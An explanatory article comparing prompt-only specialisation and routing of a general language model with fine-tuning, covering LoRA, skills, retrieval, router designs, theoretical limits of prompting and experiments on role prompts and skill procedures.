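# Specialising a general language model by prompt and routing instead of fine-tuning: cost, accuracy and routing errors

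## How a general model is turned into a domain specialist

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its output depends on its weights, the billions of numbers set by training, and on its context, the text it receives with each request. Developers train a general model for broad use, so the same model can draft a contract clause, explain a blood test or correct a spreadsheet formula. Companies often want a narrower assistant that handles one field by that field's own rules.

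A company can turn a general model, called the base model, into a domain specialist in two ways. Prompt-only specialisation adapts the model through text in its context and leaves its weights unchanged. Fine-tuning changes the weights by training the model further, either on example answers or with rewards.

Companies with several domains often write a set of instructions for each one and add a router, a component that decides where each request goes. For example, a company might give its employees one assistant for all their questions, backed by three expert agents. Each agent combines the same base model with the prompt, tools and permissions for its domain. The billing agent handles invoices and payments, the legal agent handles contracts, and the medical-benefits agent handles questions about what the health plan covers.

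### From one sentence to a new set of weights

The smallest change is to add a role prompt, or persona, which tells the model to act as an expert. The documentation for Symfony, a web framework, gives this example: "You are a billing specialist. Help users with invoices and payments." The role prompt goes in the system prompt, the standing instructions that an application places before the user's request on every call. It is stored in the application's code, and writing it requires no data. Whether it improves the answers has to be tested.

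Detailed instructions also go in the prompt and can specify much more, such as which invoices need a second approval, which system to check first, and when to pass a case to a person. They don't require a dataset either, but somebody has to know the procedure and write it down.

Long procedures crowd the context, and skills are one remedy. A skill is a folder containing a written procedure in a central text file, along with any scripts and reference files. *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills*, from Anthropic, the AI company behind the Claude models, describes the format. At the start, the system prompt holds only the name and description of each skill. If a skill seems to fit the request, the agent reads the whole central file into its context and opens other files only as needed. Anthropic's example is a skill for PDF documents, which keeps the instructions for filling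 in forms in a separate file and includes a small program that extracts form fields without being loaded into the context. The format became an open standard in December 2025. The standard's website, Agent Skills, gives legal review processes as one kind of expertise to package this way.

Developers can also automate the search for a better prompt. This method, called prompt optimisation, scores candidate prompts on example tasks, so it does need data. In a common version, a second language model analyses the errors made under the current instructions and proposes a revision. In their survey *Efficient Task Adaptation in Large Language Models*, Park, Choi and colleagues (2026) count the many model calls this search requires among its costs. They also warn that performance can vary a good deal with the phrasing of instructions and with the choice and order of examples.

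The next step up is to add worked examples to the prompt. The company might include thirty past billing questions, each with a good clerk's reply. The model picks up the task from the examples without any change to its weights, which is called in-context learning. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, gave GPT-3 as many examples as its context would hold, typically 10 to 100, where fine-tuning usually took thousands to hundreds of thousands. On the trivia test TriviaQA, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with an instruction alone, 68.0% with one example and 71.2% with the larger set. The examples have to be in the prompt on every call because the model doesn't retain them.

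Retrieval keeps the knowledge in a document store outside the model. For each request, the system searches the store and copies the relevant passages into the context. The company needs searchable documents but no example answers. This is probably the most useful method so far for the medical-benefits agent, because the terms of a health plan change and the company can update them with a new file. A tutorial by LangChain, which makes software for building agents, sets up a company assistant this way, with separate agents that search code on GitHub, internal documents in Notion and discussions in Slack.

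With an adapter, training begins. An adapter is a small set of added weights that developers train while the base model stays fixed. The usual method is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, which Hu, Shen and colleagues introduced in *LoRA* (2021). A language model's layers multiply their input $x$ by large matrices. LoRA freezes such a matrix $W_0$ and adds the product of two thin ones:

$$h = W_0x + BAx$$

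If the weight matrix $W_0$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, then $B$ is $d \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times k$, with $r$ much smaller than $d$ or $k$. Training changes only $A$ and $B$. An attention matrix in GPT-3 has 12,288 rows and 12,288 columns, so $W_0$ holds about 151 million numbers. With $r = 4$, $A$ and $B$ together hold about 98,000. In that setting, the file for one task shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. A hundred adapted versions sharing one copy of GPT-3 would therefore need about 354 gigabytes of storage instead of 35 terabytes.

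Full fine-tuning updates every weight and leaves the company with a complete second model to store and run. Like training an adapter, it uses realistic requests paired with the answers the company wants. Estimates of how many examples are needed vary widely. In its guide to fine-tuning on example answers, OpenAI accepts as few as 10, recommends starting with 50 and reports improvements at 50 to 100. If 50 good examples change nothing, it recommends rethinking the task or the prompt before collecting more. Research datasets tend to be much larger. In *LoRA Land*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained adapters for 31 tasks on between 635 and 560,000 examples each, including 1,245 for sorting customer-support calls and 17,000 for sorting legal documents.

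Unlike prompting, training can also weaken a model's general abilities. *When to Adapt* (2026) notes that adapters often do this while improving the model in their own domain. Training requires access to the weights, or a provider that will train on the customer's behalf. The second option is becoming less available, as OpenAI closed its self-serve fine-tuning to new customers on May 7, 2026, according to its *Deprecations*. Existing customers cannot start new training jobs from January 6, 2027, though their fine-tuned models will run until OpenAI retires the base models. Prompts need only the ordinary text interface, so they work on any model a company can rent.

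### One request through the routed design

Suppose an employee writes: "The clinic sent me an invoice for a scan. Does our plan pay for it?"

1. The application receives the message along with the employee's identity.
2. The router classifies the message. The employee wants to know about coverage, so the right label is medical benefits.
3. The application loads that agent's system prompt, its tools (a search of the plan documents, a lookup of past claims) and its permissions. The agent may read this employee's claims. It may not pay invoices.
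4. The model receives the system prompt and the message, searches the plan and answers.

If the router had picked the billing agent because of the word "invoice", that would have been a routing error, which is a request sent to the wrong agent. The same model would then have processed the question with instructions about supplier payments and without access to the health plan. Many designs include a general agent or a person as a fallback for when the router's confidence is low.

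The steps vary between products. In Salesforce's agent software, every user message enters through the router, which also controls which agents are available, depending on the user's state. Salesforce's *Agent Script Pattern* recommends clear descriptions and filters for this. LangChain describes a router that can split a question, send the parts to several agents at once and merge their replies. This approach might well suit the question about the scan if the employee also wants to know how to pay.

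One reason to divide the work among agents is that instructions tuned for one kind of request can make the model worse at another, according to Anthropic's *Building effective agents*. Separate prompts avoid this conflict. A company may also want only its legal department to maintain the legal agent. But LangChain itself cautions that a single agent with the right tools and prompt can often achieve similar results. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (Li, 2026) sets out when one agent with a library of skills can replace a group of agents: the agents must be able to work in sequence, share one history with no private information, and run on the same underlying model. The three agents of the example could meet those conditions if the company dropped their separate permissions. Routing errors would still be possible, because the single agent would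 have to pick the right skill from a list of short descriptions.

### How a router chooses

The simplest routers follow fixed rules, such as a list of keywords for each agent. *Routing Without Embeddings* (2026) uses regular expressions, which are patterns that match strings of characters. Rules cost almost nothing to run, and anyone can read them to see why a request went where it did. But a rule that sends every request containing "invoice" to billing will also send a question about a clinic's invoice there, even when another agent should handle it.

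A small classifier learns to route requests from past requests labelled with the correct choice. In the standard form, described in *RouterEval* (2025), an encoder turns the request into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning close together, and the classifier uses it to pick one of $m$ options. These options are models in *RouterEval* but could also be agents. Some routers instead look up the earlier requests with the nearest embeddings. UniRoute, for example, sorts past requests into clusters, records how often each model erred in each cluster, and weighs those error rates against price when a new request arrives. According to *Privacy-Preserving LLMs Routing* (2026), this kind of matching adds little delay and copes well with newly added models. *Training-Free versus Training-Based Intent Classification in LLMs* (2026) uses no separate router model and derives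 the user's intent from simple statistics of the language model's internal activity while it reads the request.

The last option is to give a language model the request and a description of each agent, and have it return the name of one. AWS's *Workflow for routing*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, presents this as the normal arrangement for assistants that span several domains. A capable model should classify the clinic's invoice as a question about coverage, but this requires an extra model call before any work begins. Combining routing methods is common. In Symfony's example, a language model does the routing and is also given a list of trigger keywords for each agent.

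Researchers compare routers with two reference points. The first is the best single option, meaning the model or agent that scores highest when it handles every request. A router that cannot beat it adds no accuracy. The second is an oracle router, a hypothetical router that picks an option that answers correctly whenever one exists, so its accuracy is the upper limit.

### Different models, or different prompts on one model

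"Routing" can mean sending different kinds of request, such as refund requests and technical questions, to different prompts and tools. It can also mean sending easy questions to a small, cheap model and hard ones to a more capable model. Anthropic lists both designs under the same heading, and people often confuse results about one with results about the other.

A router that selects between models selects between different sets of weights. One model may encode knowledge that another lacks, or be better at reasoning, so a good selection can produce a correct answer that the other model could not have given. Most research on routers is about this case.

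When a router chooses between prompts for one model, the weights stay the same, and no system prompt adds knowledge to them. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) uses 38 expert-role prompts in six domains, including a cardiologist, an economist and a corporate lawyer, and a single model writes every answer. The cardiologist prompt can change which of its knowledge the model uses and how the answer reads. It cannot supply a drug interaction that the model never learned, unless somebody writes the interaction into the prompt or a search tool fetches it. The expert agents in the running example therefore differ only in their instructions, documents, tools and permissions. Those differences can matter a great deal. For example, a legal agent that can open the company's contracts can answer questions that the model alone cannot. But because the weights don't change, benchmark gains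 from switching between models do not show that switching between prompts would bring the same gains.

Some systems combine routing with fine-tuning. In *Adaptive Minds* (2025), a base model reads the request and picks one of several LoRA adapters. The adapters share the base model, but each adds its own fine-tuned weights.

### Where these methods came from

The component techniques are all recent. Few-shot prompting, Brown and colleagues' term for including a handful of worked examples, became widely known with GPT-3 in 2020, and LoRA followed in 2021. *ExpertPrompting* (2023) automated the role prompt. For each instruction, the method writes a description of a suitable expert and then asks the model to answer as that person. Routers for commercial language models date from the same year. According to *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026), FrugalGPT, by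 Chen, Zaharia and Zou, queries one model, has a small scoring model rate the answer, and moves to the next model if the rating falls below a threshold. Also in 2023, Shnitzer and colleagues treated routing as a set of predictions, one per model. The later RouteLLM learned from people's preferences when a strong model is worth calling instead of a weak one, according to *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026).

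Whether a prompted and routed general model can replace fine-tuned ones depends on accuracy, cost and reliability under routing errors. The accuracy question is whether a billing agent with the best possible prompt answers as well as a model trained on billing. A long prompt adds to the price of every call, while training is paid for once and may allow a smaller model. Reliability depends on how often the router sends, for example, a question about a scan to the billing agent, and on what that agent does with it.

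## What theory says a prompt can and cannot do

Whether a prompted general model can match a fine-tuned one is partly a mathematical question. A prompt doesn't change the model's weights, so there may be tasks that no prompt can make it do well. Some researchers have proved such limits, while others have proved that, on the right model, a prompt can produce any behaviour that a computer program can. These results are compatible, and how much either matters for a billing or legal agent depends on their assumptions.

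### Prompting as conditioning

In pretraining, a model learns to predict many kinds of text, such as contracts, recipes, court rulings and customer emails. At the start of an unfamiliar text, its best prediction is an average over all these kinds, weighted by how common each one is. Each further word shifts the average towards the kinds that fit. A prompt works the same way, so an opening line about an overdue invoice makes billing correspondence much more probable and recipes much less so.

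Statisticians call this conditioning, and it follows Bayes' rule. If $\tau$ stands for a task, then

$$P(\tau \mid \text{prompt}) \propto P(\text{prompt} \mid \tau)\,P(\tau)$$

The last term, the prior, is the probability that pretraining gave the task before the prompt. Conditioning on the prompt multiplies this prior by how well the task fits the prompt, so a task with a prior of zero stays at zero whatever the prompt contains. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, concludes that in-context learning can be very efficient on familiar families of tasks but inherits the assumptions of the pretraining data. *From Prompt Engineering to Programmatic Prompting* (2026) describes the same limit in terms of a model's reachable set, the behaviours that some input can produce, and says that prompting searches within this set while fine-tuning changes it.

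### The two-coin example

Genewein, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, studied the limits of conditioning with coin flips, because the best possible forecast for a coin has an exact formula. Their pretraining data came from coins of every bias between 0 and 1, all equally likely, where the bias is the probability of heads. After $h$ heads and $t$ tails, the best forecast that the next flip will be heads is

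$$\frac{h+1}{h+t+2}$$

A prompt for this predictor is a run of made-up flips placed before the real ones. It works well for a single coin. With 20 heads and 80 tails in front, the forecast starts at 21/102, or about 0.21, which is nearly right for a coin with bias 0.2. A longer prefix in the same proportion can bring the forecast arbitrarily close to 0.2. The same is true of any single task that pretraining covered.

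Now suppose that someone picks one of two coins at random, with biases 0.2 and 0.8, and keeps flipping it. Ten heads in a row are about a million times likelier from the second coin, so the right forecast is 0.80. The unprompted predictor gives 11/12, or 0.92. It overshoots because it still allows for coins with a bias of 0.9 or 0.95, which are not in play. The formula gives these forecasts for some possible prefixes:

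| Prefix | Forecast of heads after ten heads | Forecast of heads after ten tails |
|---|---|---|
| Correct forecast for the two coins | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| No prefix | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| 50 heads, 50 tails | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| 80 heads, 20 tails | 0.81 | 0.72 |

A balanced prefix of 50 heads and 50 tails is strong evidence of a fair coin, so it does not express "either coin". Ten more heads only move the forecast to 61/112, or 0.54. A lopsided prefix suits one coin but gives very poor forecasts for the other.

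No prefix can give the predictor the distribution over the bias $\theta$ that the two-coin task needs, which has two peaks, at 0.2 and 0.8, and nothing in between. The predictor starts with a flat distribution. Each head in the prefix multiplies it by $\theta$ and each tail multiplies it by $1-\theta$, so the result has a single peak however many flips the prefix contains. That peak narrows as the prefix grows.

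Retraining removes the limit because it changes the prior. On flips from the two coins, the predictor with the lowest error assigns probability only to the biases 0.2 and 0.8, so training pushes the weights towards that predictor. After one flip lands heads, its forecast for the next flip rises from 0.50 to 0.68, and after ten heads it reaches 0.80.

Genewein and colleagues confirmed this on two small neural networks, one of them a single-layer transformer, the type of network behind current language models. They tried every prefix of six flips, as well as soft prompts, which are lists of trained numbers fed to the network in place of real symbols. For the single coin, a soft prompt of length six reached the optimum, though no sequence of six real flips did. For the two coins, neither real flips nor soft prompts reached it, even when the soft prompt was lengthened to 25. Retraining all the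 weights did, and so did LoRA on the transformer. Both methods permanently change the original predictor. The researchers also cite experiments in which learning from the context generalised better than learning in the weights.

The example supports only a limited conclusion. The shortfall shrinks as real flips come in. After 100 flips of the 0.8 coin, with about 80 heads, the unprompted forecast is already 0.79. The result also depends on the prior. If pretraining had included no coins with a bias between 1/3 and 2/3, the posterior would still have had two peaks after a balanced prefix.

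More importantly, the coin predictor takes only flips as input. A user can tell a language model in one sentence that the coin's bias is either 0.2 or 0.8, and a capable model can do the arithmetic. In their appendix, Genewein and colleagues describe a predictor that treats the prefix as a program for computing the desired prior, so prompting can produce any mixture of coins. They call the construction artificial but suggest that a mixture over programs may describe the largest models better. The two-coin proof therefore does not show that a billing agent would fail with two kinds of invoice.

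Their other limit, which seems more relevant to specialists, is that prompting cannot produce behaviour substantially unlike anything in the pretraining mixture. They cite Petrov, Torr and Bibi, who found that prompts and related methods can draw out skills a model already has but may be unable to teach it tasks that need new patterns of attention. It is hard to know in advance which tasks those are for a large model trained on much of the internet.

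Routing can avoid the two-coin limit. A router that correctly identifies the coin can choose between a prefix that works for 0.2 and one that works for 0.8. The last row of the table shows the effect of a routing error. With the 0.8 prefix in front of the 0.2 coin, the forecast is still 0.72 after ten tails, and it takes about 500 flips to fall to 0.30.

### Limits on ordinary text prompts

*On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves several theorems about prompts made of ordinary text. It defines a task as a finite list of queries with their correct answers. One prompt has to serve the whole list, and it succeeds if it makes the correct answers probable enough.

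Deciding whether a suitable prompt of reasonable length exists is NP-complete, even for a task with one query. Anyone can check a proposed prompt quickly, but nobody knows a method that finds a suitable one quickly in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists. The proof starts from a standard hard problem, in which true-or-false variables have to satisfy a list of conditions. It then constructs a transformer for which finding a working prompt amounts to solving that problem.

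This result concerns worst cases and perfect solutions. Yu and colleagues note that it does not extend to search methods that accept a locally good prompt, as most practical methods do. Finding the best weights for a neural network is also NP-hard in general, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer fine-tuning.

Yu and colleagues also proved that, for any fixed model, there are tasks that no prompt of reasonable length can make it solve. For certain pairs of queries, the model's outputs become more alike as the prompt gets longer, so it cannot give long, different answers to both. But if the answers have a maximum length and the model's designer knows the queries in advance, there is a model that a prompt can steer to any set of answers.

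The theorems on prompt length rest on a similar dilution effect. A transformer divides a fixed total of attention among everything in its context. As an answer gets longer, the model's own output gradually outweighs a short prompt, so the prompt may improve the opening but hardly changes the average quality of a very long answer. A prompt far longer than the query and answer outweighs the query. In the extreme, the model gives the same answer to all queries that have the same length and the same last word. Prompts whose length is proportional to the answer's can avoid both problems, though Yu and colleagues prove this only for some specially chosen models.

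These theorems guarantee that the effects appear at some length, but they give no usable figure for any real model. Yu and colleagues ran a small test on 90 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. The short prompt asked for a strict step-by-step proof. The matched prompt was a hint specific to each problem, about a tenth as long as the answer. The long prompt contained the hints for all 90 problems. The table gives the number of problems solved at the first attempt.

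| Model | No prompt | Short prompt | Matched hint | All 90 hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 12 | 12 | 42 | 30 |
| Qwen-14B | 19 | 19 | 72 | 61 |
| LLaMA-70B | 30 | 30 | 75 | 59 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 59 | 59 | 84 | 77 |

The success of the matched hints is weak evidence for the theory, because Yu and colleagues made them by compressing the answers, and any hint taken from the answer ought to help. Every model also did much better with the long prompt than with no prompt, even though the long prompt was roughly nine times as long as a typical answer, so its length did not stop the models from responding to the query.

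The gap between the last two columns is more relevant to the routed design. With 89 irrelevant hints added, each model solved between 7 and 16 fewer problems, and in some failures the model applied a method meant for another problem. This is a reason to give the billing agent only the billing instructions. The experimenters picked the right hint every time, however, and a routed system would need something that does the same.

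The last of these theorems is about testing. A prompt may do well on the examples used to choose it and badly on new requests. Suppose the prompt has at most $L$ tokens (words or word fragments), the vocabulary has $T$ tokens, and there are $N$ test examples. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the success rate on the examples differs from the success rate on all requests by at most

$$\frac{\sqrt{8L\ln(T+1)}+\sqrt{0.5\ln(1/\delta)}}{\sqrt{N}}$$

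The number of examples therefore has to grow in proportion to the length of the prompt. Yu and colleagues show that slower growth is not enough in the worst case.

Taken literally, the formula requires about 945,000 examples for a guarantee to within ten percentage points at 95% confidence, given a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a prompt of 100 tokens. The number is large because the bound covers every possible prompt at once, including any that fit the examples by luck. If a person writes the prompt first and then tests it on fresh examples, a standard statistical bound gives the same guarantee with about 185. The theorem matters most for automatic prompt optimisation, which tries many prompts on the same examples. Scoring the winning prompt on examples that the search never used avoids this problem.

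### How much a prompt can carry

*Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues, 2025) proves that the number of question-and-answer pairs a transformer can reliably reproduce from a prompt grows at most in proportion to the prompt's length. The pairs could be the products and prices in a company's price list. The proof is a counting argument. A small change to the prompt can change the output only by a limited amount, so prompts of a given length have a limited number of distinguishable effects. The number of possible sets of answers grows exponentially with the number of pairs, so with enough pairs it far exceeds the number of effects, and most sets cannot be produced by any prompt of that length.

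The bound applies to pairs that follow no pattern, such as the items and prices in a price list. A rule can cover far more cases with less text. For example, one line requiring a second approval for invoices above a certain sum is enough for any number of invoices.

Meyer and colleagues also proved that the total has a ceiling, however long the prompt is. The ceiling is probably far too high to matter. Ignoring constants and a logarithmic factor, it grows as $(2Lr)^d$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions in which the model represents a token, $r$ is the largest size of such a representation, and $L$ measures how much the output can change when the input changes. For BERT-base, a small model from 2018, $d$ is 768 and $r$ is around 30. Even if $L$ were only 1, the ceiling would have more than 1,300 digits.

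*Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (Wang, Chauhan and colleagues, 2023), a forerunner of this work, showed that for a single-layer transformer, there are datasets of just two examples that no prompt of any length can make it reproduce. Both examples end in the same token, so the prompt's contribution to the attention at that token points in the same direction for both and can differ only in strength. If the two answers require contributions in incompatible directions, no prompt can supply both.

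Changing the weights easily avoids this limit. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, lengthening the soft prompt stopped reducing the error beyond a certain point, while LoRA reduced it to almost zero. The limit may not apply to production models, because they have dozens of layers and later layers can rework the first layer's output. Wang and colleagues extended their analysis to deeper models only under strict conditions on the weights and prompt size, and they list extending the two-example result as an open problem.

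Another kind of limit applies when the necessary information never reaches the model. *On the Limits of Prompt-Conditioned Language Models as General-Purpose Solvers* (Mguni, Ma and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a patient who reports pain on a ten-point scale. If the underlying severity runs from 0 to 1, then 0.61 and 0.69 are both reported as 7, although they might call for different treatment. The best possible prediction is the middle of the range reported as 7, and some error remains however large the model is and however much data it has seen.

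Fine-tuning doesn't help here, since a model with new weights still receives the same 7. Mguni and colleagues suggest richer inputs, such as images or external memory. In the running example, the medical-benefits agent needs to look up the employee's claims, because no prompt or training run could supply what the clinic billed last month.

Retrieval also weakens the limits on capacity, because Yu, Meyer, Wang and their colleagues all assume one fixed prompt for every query. If the price list is in a document store, each prompt needs only the line relevant to its query.

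### Models on which a prompt can do anything

In the opposite direction, Wang and colleagues constructed a transformer and proved that, with the right prompt, it can approximate any function from a very broad class as closely as desired. The construction rounds all inputs and outputs to a grid, which leaves a finite number of possible functions. The weights encode all of these functions, and each function has its own prompt that selects it.

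*Ask, and it shall be given* (Qiu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives a stronger result for a single transformer of fixed size. The prompt is a program in a small language whose instructions move along a tape, write a 0 or a 1, or jump to another instruction. The transformer carries out the program step by step and writes each step into its context to keep track of its place. With a suitable prompt, it can compute anything that any computer can. If a program takes $t$ steps on an ordinary theoretical computer, the transformer needs at most on the order of $t \log t$ steps.

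The theorems appear to conflict partly because they are about different models. Qiu and colleagues designed the weights so that prompts would work, whereas the single-layer result of Wang and colleagues takes the model's weights as given. Yu and colleagues give a similar reason why their theorems don't contradict Qiu's.

The two setups also differ technically. Qiu's transformer calculates with perfect precision and uses an idealised form of attention that goes entirely to the best-matching positions, however long the context is. A short instruction therefore keeps its effect in a long context, and a long prompt does not weaken the effect of the query, so the dilution in Yu's proofs does not occur. Qiu's model also writes out its intermediate steps before the answer, while Yu and colleagues score the answer as a direct continuation of the query.

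Some of these constructions are impractical. Meyer and colleagues calculated that one of them, by Jerry Yao-Chieh Hu and colleagues, would need a prompt size of more than $10^{10^{640}}$ to store just two question-and-answer pairs.

Commercial models lie between the two extremes. Nobody set their weights by hand to run programs, but they can often follow a written procedure, keep their working in the context and pass calculations to a tool. The impossibility proofs do not cover a system that does all of this, but nor is a trained model guaranteed by the universality proofs to follow the procedure correctly. Experiments are needed to find out whether, for example, a billing agent correctly follows a ten-page approval manual.

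## Experiments on what is written in the prompt: roles and procedures

Researchers have tested both role prompts and procedures, which set out the steps, tools and checks for a job. The billing agent's system prompt might contain both, with one line telling it that it is a billing specialist and several pages on how to approve an invoice. In experiments so far, roles mostly change the form of an answer, but do little to improve its accuracy and sometimes lower it. Good procedures can greatly raise success rates on tasks that depend on specialised steps, but many published procedures have no measurable effect.

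### What a role changes

Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, gave twelve role prompts to six open models. All six models are small by current standards, and five have 7 or 8 billion weights. Eight roles are experts in a field, such as mathematics, coding or the humanities, and four describe a way of behaving, such as that of a critic or a safety monitor. Each role comes in three lengths. The shortest is a label of about five tokens, such as "You are a mathematician", and the longest uses about 150 tokens to describe the expert's knowledge, habits and priorities.

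The researchers measured knowledge with MMLU, a test of 14,042 multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. Accuracy was 71.6% without a role, 68.0% with the shortest roles and 66.3% with the longest. It fell in all four of the test's subject groups. Hu and colleagues suggest that a role puts the model into a mode of following instructions, which interferes with recalling facts.

Those three figures seem to come from one model, Qwen2.5-7B. The results for each model, with a suitable role for each group of questions, vary much more:

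| Model | MMLU accuracy, no role | MMLU accuracy, matched role |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 59.8% | 58.4% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 53.1% | 50.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.7% | 69.0% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 52.6% | 34.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.4% | 46.3% |

The largest drop probably overstates the loss of knowledge. On social science questions, Llama's accuracy fell from 77.3% to 21.8%, below the roughly 25% expected from guessing among four options. The role only described a helpful and accurate assistant. The researchers scored this test by comparing the probabilities each model gave to the letters A, B, C and D as its next token, rather than having it write out an answer. A role that makes the model likelier to open with a full sentence could distort those probabilities without changing the answer it would eventually have written. An agent in service writes its answers in full, so it might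 lose less accuracy.

Roles had mixed effects on written answers. The researchers tested these with MT-Bench, 80 two-turn conversations in eight categories, and had another language model grade each answer from 1 to 10. The long roles raised the average grade by 0.65 for extracting information from text, 0.60 for science and engineering, and 0.40 for reasoning. They also helped with writing and role-play, but lowered the average grade by 0.65 for coding, 0.20 for the humanities and 0.10 for mathematics.

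One model with the writing role, for example, was asked for an email requesting feedback on a financial report. It added a subject line and a list of points to comment on, and its grade rose from 7 to 9. Another model, given the role of a mathematician, failed an easy question about the chance that two dice total at least 3. It counted nine outcomes below 3 when there is only one, and its grade fell from 9 to 1.5.

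Each category has only ten conversations, so the smaller differences could easily be noise. Hu and colleagues attribute the gain in science to a more structured format, which the grader favoured, and say that the role added no facts.

The clearest benefit was in refusing harmful requests. With the long safety-monitor role, the model refused 70.9% of attacks on the JailbreakBench test, up from 53.2%. The five-token version produced about half of that gain. Longer roles helped with refusals and format, but lowered accuracy on MMLU more.

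Two of the six models are reasoning models, trained on step-by-step solutions from a larger model, DeepSeek-R1. On MT-Bench, every role raised their grades in reasoning, coding and science, whatever the role's field. An expert role that matched the question's field did hardly better than a random one. Hu and colleagues think that any long opening text triggered the kind of reasoning these models were trained on. The two models refused almost no attacks, with or without the safety-monitor role, because their extra training had erased the original models' safety behaviour. This agrees with the account of prompting as conditioning, in which a prompt can only draw on behaviour that the weights already support.

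### Applying a role only where it helps

Since roles improve some answers and damage others, Hu and colleagues built a system called PRISM that keeps the benefits and drops the role elsewhere. The base model produces all the training material:

1. For each of the twelve roles, the model writes requests that such an expert should be good at answering.
2. The model answers every request twice, once with the role in its prompt and once without.
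3. The model compares the two answers, then compares them again in the opposite order. The answer written with the role has to win both times to count as better.
4. The researchers train a gate, which decides for each request whether a role would help.
5. They train a LoRA adapter to produce the winning answers without any role in the prompt.

The gate is a very small classifier. It takes $h(x)$, the model's internal representation of the request $x$ after the first layer, and computes

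$$R(x) = \sigma(W \cdot h(x))$$

where $W$ is a list of trained weights and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. If $R(x)$ is at least 0.5, the system switches the adapter on. Otherwise the unmodified base model answers.

The next table gives a composite score out of 100 that covers knowledge, written answers and refusals.

| Model | No role | Matched role | Gated adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
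| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.8 | 72.2 | 73.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 79.9 | 71.4 | 81.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.5 | 64.6 | 70.3 |

Accuracy on MMLU stayed at the base model's level in all three cases. Without the gate, the adapter affected every request, and Qwen's accuracy fell from 71.7% to 67.4%. With Qwen, the gate switched the adapter on for about 6% of MMLU questions and 73% to 78% of the harmful requests, although nobody had labelled either kind. For the two reasoning models, the gate left more than 97% of requests to the base model, and the composite score rose by less than one point.

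PRISM is a small router with two options, one of which is to use no role. The usual routed design lacks this option because it sends every request to an expert agent with a role prompt. Even a router that always picked the right agent could therefore lower accuracy on factual questions. A company can avoid this by leaving the role out of any agent that scores better without it.

### Larger tests of roles

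Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023) questioned the value of role prompts before PRISM. In *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, they tested 162 roles on 2,410 MMLU questions, using open models from four families. Of these roles, 112 were occupations and the rest were relationships, such as mother or friend. No role did significantly better than a prompt without a role, and some did worse. Roles from the question's own field did slightly better than others. Choosing the best role for each question would have raised accuracy considerably, but automatic methods for finding that role often did no better than chance.

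The study also gives some reason to doubt the size of the drop in the PRISM experiments. Zheng and colleagues found Qwen2.5-7B insensitive to all 162 roles, yet Hu and colleagues measured a loss of 3.6 points on what seems to be the same model with equally short roles. The studies used different questions and prompts, so some of that loss may come from the test set-up.

Roles do change models' answers, although they don't reliably improve them on factual tests. In *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024) compared a different set of 162 roles with 30 rewordings of "a helpful assistant". Results varied more between roles than between rewordings for all seven models and all five datasets.

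In *Principled Personas*, Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) propose that an expert role should, at minimum, not make a model's answers worse in its field. For example, a model acting as a biology expert should answer biology questions at least as well as it does with no role. They tested nine open models on 27 tasks in factual knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. Expert roles met this requirement on 78% to 100% of tasks, depending on the model and the type of role.

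This is a lenient standard, since a drop too small to be statistically significant still passes. Improvements were less common. Llama-3.1-70B did best, improving on 37% of tasks when its role was a fairly specific expert chosen for each question, such as an expert in ancient history. Gemma-2-27B, when given very narrow expert roles, got worse on 22% of tasks and better on half as many. On average, each step towards a more specialised expert added only 0.8 percentage points, each step in education added 0.7, and each step towards the right field added 0.2.

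Irrelevant details, such as a name or a favourite colour for the model, did more damage, lowering accuracy by almost 30 points in the worst case. That figure comes from the worst of twelve names or six colours on each task, so a typical name would do less harm. Still, many companies give their assistants a name and a personality, and probably few check whether this affects the answers. An instruction to ignore such details helped only the largest models, with 70 billion weights or more.

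None of these studies tested a frontier model of 2026, and their results suggest different effects on one. Hu and colleagues saw larger gains and larger losses in models with more training in following system prompts, which commercial models certainly have. Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that larger models made better use of expert roles written for the individual question, but were no more robust to irrelevant details. For the billing agent, a role is probably worth trying if the company wants a certain tone or format, but it is unlikely to get more invoices right.

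### What a good procedure adds

A skill's written procedure and supporting files can supply the billing rules that the line "You are a billing specialist" lacks. In *SoK*, a survey of skills for agents, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) define a skill by four parts: a condition for when it applies, the steps, a rule for when the job is finished, and an interface through which the agent calls it. They compare the difference between skills and stored facts to psychology's distinction between knowing how and knowing that.

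The main evidence that skills work comes from *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 87 tasks in eight domains. Most of the tasks would take a human specialist one to four hours. Each includes data, instructions, one to seven skills, and an automatic pass-or-fail test. The skills give guidance for a whole class of problems, and the organisers rejected any that gave away the solution to the particular task.

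The researchers tested 18 configurations, each pairing a model with a harness, the program that gives the model access to files, commands and tools. Every configuration attempted each task three times with the skills available and three times without them. With the skills, the average pass rate rose from 33.9% to 50.5%, a gain of 16.6 percentage points. All 18 configurations improved, by amounts ranging from 4.1 points for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to 25.7 for GLM 5.1. GPT-5.5 reached the highest pass rate, rising from 51.5% to 67.3%. The gain also varied with the harness, as Claude Opus 4.7 improved by 18.2 points in Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness, and by 11.1 in OpenHands, an open-source one.

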